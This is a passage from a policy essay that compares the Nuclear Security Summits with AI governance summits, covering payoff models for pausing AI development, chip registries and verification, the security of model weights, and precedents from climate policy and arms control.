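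Guarding uranium is worth more than it costs, but governments needed four summits to do more of it, partly because the benefit they see depends on how likely they think an attack is. An official who thinks an attack is only a tenth as likely will put the saving at 0.5 instead of 5, which is less than the cost of the guards. Tobey considers complacency the greatest single threat to nuclear security. A bomb made from one country's uranium might also go off in another, so the owner may count only part of the damage that guarding it would prevent. The United States helped to solve this by paying for much of the work abroad. Countries' interests in nuclear security therefore coincided less than Tobey suggests, but attention and money could overcome this because better security did not require any country to fall behind a rival.

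Beliefs matter just as much for AI. In this example, a government pauses alone only if it values the extra safety more than the advantage it gives up, which is worth 4. If each government valued the safety at 5 instead of 2, pausing alone would bring it 5 − 4 = 1, and both would pause without any agreement. Most governments are probably far from valuing safety that highly. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, writes that governments at the New Delhi summit treated AI less as a hazard than as an economic asset to win.

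An agreement can change the payoffs by adding a penalty. Suppose a country that continues loses access to advanced chips, which lowers its payoff by 3. It then gets 3 instead of 6 if its rival pauses, and −3 instead of 0 if its rival continues, so pausing is better in both cases. But if inspectors catch only half the violators, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is less than the 2 a country gains by continuing. The agreement then fails, even though the same penalty would be large enough if every violator were caught.

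Repetition can also help sustain a joint pause. A country that breaks the pause gains 2 at once but loses 4 in every later round if its rival stops pausing in response. Keeping the pause is worthwhile if the country values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if rivals notice a breach, and it fails if a country expects a short lead in AI to give it lasting dominance, because it would then have little to fear from later rounds.

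Real competition is more complicated than a game between two countries with two choices. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In this model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched.

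Still, the simple example fits the way several AI companies have weakened their promises to pause.

### Uranium can be moved, but software can be copied

AI has no close equivalent of the uranium removals, which were the most durable result of the nuclear summits. When Ukraine shipped uranium to Russia, no copy of it stayed behind. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. A company could therefore delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

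However, developers need chips to train a model, and chips can be counted. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supply chain for frontier AI is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

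Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording its owner in a registry and auditing chips at random. Auditors could also send mathematical challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditors would learn only that it was in use, not what it was computing. A chip registry would give AI summits a quantity that, like a stock of HEU, a government could make a pledge about and outsiders could check.

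Counting chips has limits too. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also find no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, which others can run without repeating the training. A registry would therefore help identify who can train the next large model, but would be much less useful for tracking copies of existing ones. Belfield also accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

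### Private companies and young institutions

Governments held most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, but private companies build frontier AI. A president could promise to ship uranium out of a state laboratory and order officials to do it. Most leaders at an AI summit have no frontier developer in their country, and the others would have to persuade a company or pass a law to keep a similar promise.

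The difference in private ownership is smaller than it looks. Tobey writes that much nuclear and radiological material and many large nuclear facilities are in private hands. The United States did not require private holders of bomb material to secure it until a large quantity of highly enriched uranium disappeared in 1965. Companies from about 35 countries took part in the industry summits held alongside the leaders' meetings, and in 2016 the participants promised to secure their material at least to IAEA standards.

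The more important difference is that nuclear companies already had regulators who could make such standards compulsory. Governments could create similar powers over AI. Belfield describes a gradual route in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs and later need its permission to release a risky model. But governments have recently been moving away from compulsory rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Trump administration's approach in mid-2026 as voluntary and focused on security and adoption, and reports that the EU had deferred parts of its AI Act.

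One advantage of private control is that summit organisers have fewer people to persuade. Belfield thinks rules for frontier AI can concentrate on five to ten very large companies. If those companies all kept a promise, it would cover most frontier AI, whereas fifty governments at the nuclear summits had to pass their promises on to hundreds of sites.

AI also has few treaties and no equivalent of the IAEA, though it does have some new institutions. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026 with the new scientific panel's first report available to it, and Brookings reports that China is building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

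This gap may be mostly due to age, since the IAEA was founded in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. But even an established agency may lack the power to enforce its rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors confirmed violations. The agency could report Iran to the UN Security Council but could not impose sanctions itself.

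The older institutions helped the summits mainly by giving leaders specific actions to pledge. A government that needed a house gift to announce could ratify the CPPNM Amendment, invite an IPPAS mission or pay into the Nuclear Security Fund. Leaders at an AI summit have fewer such options, so the organisers would have to prepare more of them.

### Fast technology and disputed danger

Uranium is as usable in a bomb today as it was in 1945, so removing it is still worthwhile. AI changes much faster. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and another increase of that size is possible by 2030. His September 2024 paper discusses GPT-5 and Claude 4 as future models, and newer ones have already replaced both. A promise about one kind of model could be out of date within two years, the interval between nuclear summits.

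Some commitments remain relevant as AI changes. A company that promises to test every new model before release, for example, does not need a new pledge each time its models improve. Summits can also adapt more easily than treaties. Sethi contrasts the nuclear summits, which took up the Fukushima accident and cybersecurity as they became urgent, with the NPT, which has hardly changed in 50 years.

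Rapid change may even help diplomacy for a while. Hatz describes a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The American Baruch Plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. A sudden advance in AI could create a similar opportunity, but countries that were behind would have the same reason to be suspicious.

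Disagreement about the danger is a larger obstacle. Sethi thinks the nuclear summits succeeded partly because American and Russian views of nuclear terrorism converged between 2010 and 2015. Several scholars in Hatz's review see no comparable agreement on AI and contrast this with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima.

Agreement about the danger of nuclear terrorism took a long time. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Condon warned of it in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Decades later, a study from the RAND research institute still described a nuclear explosion as the least likely terrorist threat. Many security officials doubted the danger even during the summits. The summits could work without convincing everybody because leaders took the threat seriously enough to approve steps that required little of them.

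By that standard, governments already agree enough about AI for some modest measures. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the security concerns about Anthropic's Claude Mythos were a reason for the two countries to start a dialogue. They wanted the talks to build a common understanding first, without negotiating specific results. The sherpas' threat briefings before 2010 served much the same purpose.

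### Separating civilian from military use

Both series of summits have largely set military uses aside. This was easier for nuclear material because the uranium in university reactors was kept and guarded separately from the uranium in warheads. With AI, the same general-purpose model can help a company write software and help an army plan an operation.

Hatz cites Hickey, who studied a US-Soviet missile treaty and concluded that future AI agreements will need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Without them, a limit on civilian models would also restrict what armed forces can buy, so governments would resist it more. If the limit exempted military projects, a country could continue the same research by calling it military.

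Some narrow military pledges might avoid this problem. Davenport suggests that nuclear-armed countries publicly declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The United States included such a pledge in early versions of a political statement it proposed in February 2023. A government that did not intend to let a machine make this decision would lose nothing by signing, and nobody would have to separate military models from civilian ones. However, outsiders would find it very hard to check whether governments were keeping the pledge.

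### Which AI measures resemble nuclear security

The payoff example suggests that organisers can sort possible pledges by whether a country or company would benefit from acting alone, and by what it would lose to a rival that did nothing.

| Measure | Benefit of acting alone | Possible loss to a rival | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Large, since the owner keeps its product and its lead | Very little | Guarding uranium |
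| Sharing incident reports | Modest, but larger if others also report | Reputation and some technical secrets | Sharing information on smuggling |
| Developing joint testing methods | Lower costs and comparable results | Small, unless the tests reveal secrets | IAEA guidance and practice guides |
| Delaying the release of a model | Fewer accidents | Customers and revenue | Arms control |
| Limiting how capable models become | Some shared safety | Possibly a lasting lead | Arms control |

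Protecting model weights is the closest match to securing nuclear materials. It benefits the owner directly, and rivals are also safer if criminals cannot steal a dangerous model. As with uranium, owners can still neglect security that benefits them. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security and reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. A summit deadline might speed up this work, but it would do nothing about companies that deliberately publish their weights.

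Incident reports fit less well. A company that reports an accident embarrasses itself and lets its competitors learn from the mistake. Each company therefore has more reason to report if it expects the others to do the same. In Hatz's review, a study by Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report, so that they cannot redefine an embarrassing accident afterwards.

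Countries can share general testing methods fairly easily, but detailed tests may be harder to share. Hatz summarises research by Ding showing that when the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, the more complex technologies required experts to work together closely. This took a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In AI, a guide to reporting test results would cause few problems, but a joint test of whether a model can design weapons might reveal both what the model can do and what the testers know about weapons.

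Limits on release or capability face the full prisoner's dilemma, so countries would want proof that their rivals were complying. Wasil and colleagues studied five international arrangements on dangerous technologies and concluded that verification was essential. The clearest failure among the five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections and relies on countries to report on themselves. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while a member, and defectors later exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

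According to CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, AI companies and governments similarly hesitate to open up their models and computing work because inspectors might learn about sensitive capabilities. CNAS recommends research into methods that could confirm particular facts about a model without revealing the rest. Hatz also cites Baker, who is more optimistic than most and thinks that checks on chips could make AI agreements about as verifiable as past nuclear ones if countries develop the methods early enough.

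The details of a measure can move it from one group to the other. A safety test that takes two days is little burden to a company, but one that takes six months delays a release and gives competitors time to catch up. Organisers who want voluntary pledges therefore have good reason to invest in faster tests.

### Do voluntary pledges fail where countries compete?

Climate policy is a good test, since Tobey names carbon emissions as a field where acting alone is costly. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, with its voluntary national targets, and forecasts of warming have fallen since. But global emissions are higher than in 2015, and the pledges together fall short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United States has also withdrawn from the agreement twice.

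This record mostly supports Tobey. Countries have found it easier to cut emissions when doing so also saved money, for example as solar power became cheaper. The pledges could encourage such steps, but they could not make governments accept large costs for the benefit of others. The agreement also had a more detailed reporting system than the nuclear summits, so better reporting alone would probably not make costly AI pledges work.

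Fewer countries matter for frontier AI than for climate change. Almost 200 countries share the benefit of lower emissions, and a small country's restraint barely affects the temperature. Frontier AI depends mainly on two countries and a few companies. Each can watch the others and respond, which makes it easier to agree that each will hold back if the others do. But one that stops alone may also lose much more than a country that cuts its emissions alone.

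Nuclear arms control offers better evidence that voluntary restraint can hold between rivals. The treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet Davenport wrote in 2024 that it had effectively halted test explosions worldwide. A few countries, notably North Korea, tested after the treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the major powers refrained for decades. Wasil and colleagues note that after Russia suspended the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 2023, both Russia and the United States said they would keep to its limits.

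Voluntary restraint seems to last best when rivals can observe each other and one breach brings little advantage. In the nuclear cases, monitoring stations can detect an explosion, and a country with thousands of warheads gains little from one more test or a few more missiles. The New START case is weaker evidence because inspections had stopped, which made it hard to confirm that either country was complying. Under an AI pause, rivals would currently struggle to observe each other, and one breach might bring a significant advantage.

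In a 2024 report, Davenport proposes using the nuclear summits' methods for disarmament. She suggests three summits, two to three years apart, with house gifts, gift baskets and preferably a common reporting form. Countries might publish how many warheads they have, freeze that number or give up certain cruise missiles. She would prefer a country without nuclear weapons, or the UN secretary-general, to host the summits, because China or Russia could dismiss an American project.

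Only some of the pledges on her list pass the payoff test. A country that pays to clean up an old test site gives its rivals no advantage, so that pledge could work as a house gift. A freeze is much harder. China had about 500 warheads when Davenport wrote, and the Pentagon expected it to have as many as 1,000 by 2030, so a Chinese freeze would have locked in a large American and Russian lead. Davenport replies that even a unilateral American freeze would put pressure on Russia to follow. That is possible, but it assumes that Russia would care more about the pressure than about the chance to get ahead.

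Davenport acknowledges that the nuclear summits benefited from a shared and uncontroversial goal, and that many people may find disarmament summits impractical. Her proposal is untested, so it is not evidence that pledging works between rivals. It does include a useful distinction from research on small groups of countries, which tend to succeed when slow procedures are the obstacle and do worse when they reproduce the divisions of a larger group. Countries that want to share AI incident reports are mostly held back by slow procedures, while those considering a pause are divided into opposing camps.

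The Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort against epidemics, copied the summits' opt-in gift baskets as "action packages", according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. Rohlfing believes the opt-in model could have "far-reaching applications well beyond nuclear security". Health is a favourable example, though, because a country that improves its defences against epidemics protects itself as well as its neighbours.

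### What researchers have made of the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 studies, found through academic databases and the web, that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and safety rules within countries. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress how poorly it fits AI. Critics mention many of the differences described above, especially that software can be copied, that developers are private and that AI changes rapidly.

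Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because researchers use it for more than finding institutions to copy. They borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. In their version, each power refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI systems. Researchers also look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan's apparent bias towards the country that was ahead, and use the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that governments should consider equally bold ones today.

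A 2023 article in *Horizons*, an international affairs journal, answers critics of using nuclear governance as a model for AI but also discusses the limits of the comparison. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues that experts should adapt nuclear tools to AI, but notes the objection that they cannot copy those tools exactly.

There is a good case for this broader use of history, because differences can also teach useful lessons, such as that house gifts are unlikely to produce a pause in AI development. But several of the researchers Hatz cites warn against relying on a single history, since nobody can rerun the nuclear age to find out which decisions mattered.

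Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. If they are right, AI summits may have to focus for now on measures that would benefit countries even without such an agreement.

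No published study seems to have compared the nuclear and AI summits directly. Hatz's review does not discuss the Nuclear Security Summits, and Velasco and colleagues take their models mainly from the G7, the G20 and the climate conferences. The gap is surprising because the AI summits, like the nuclear summits, rely on voluntary promises, whereas the much-discussed IAEA inspections rest on legal agreements. A comparison may still exist, since Hatz covered only works in English and searched for terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", which a paper about summits might not use.
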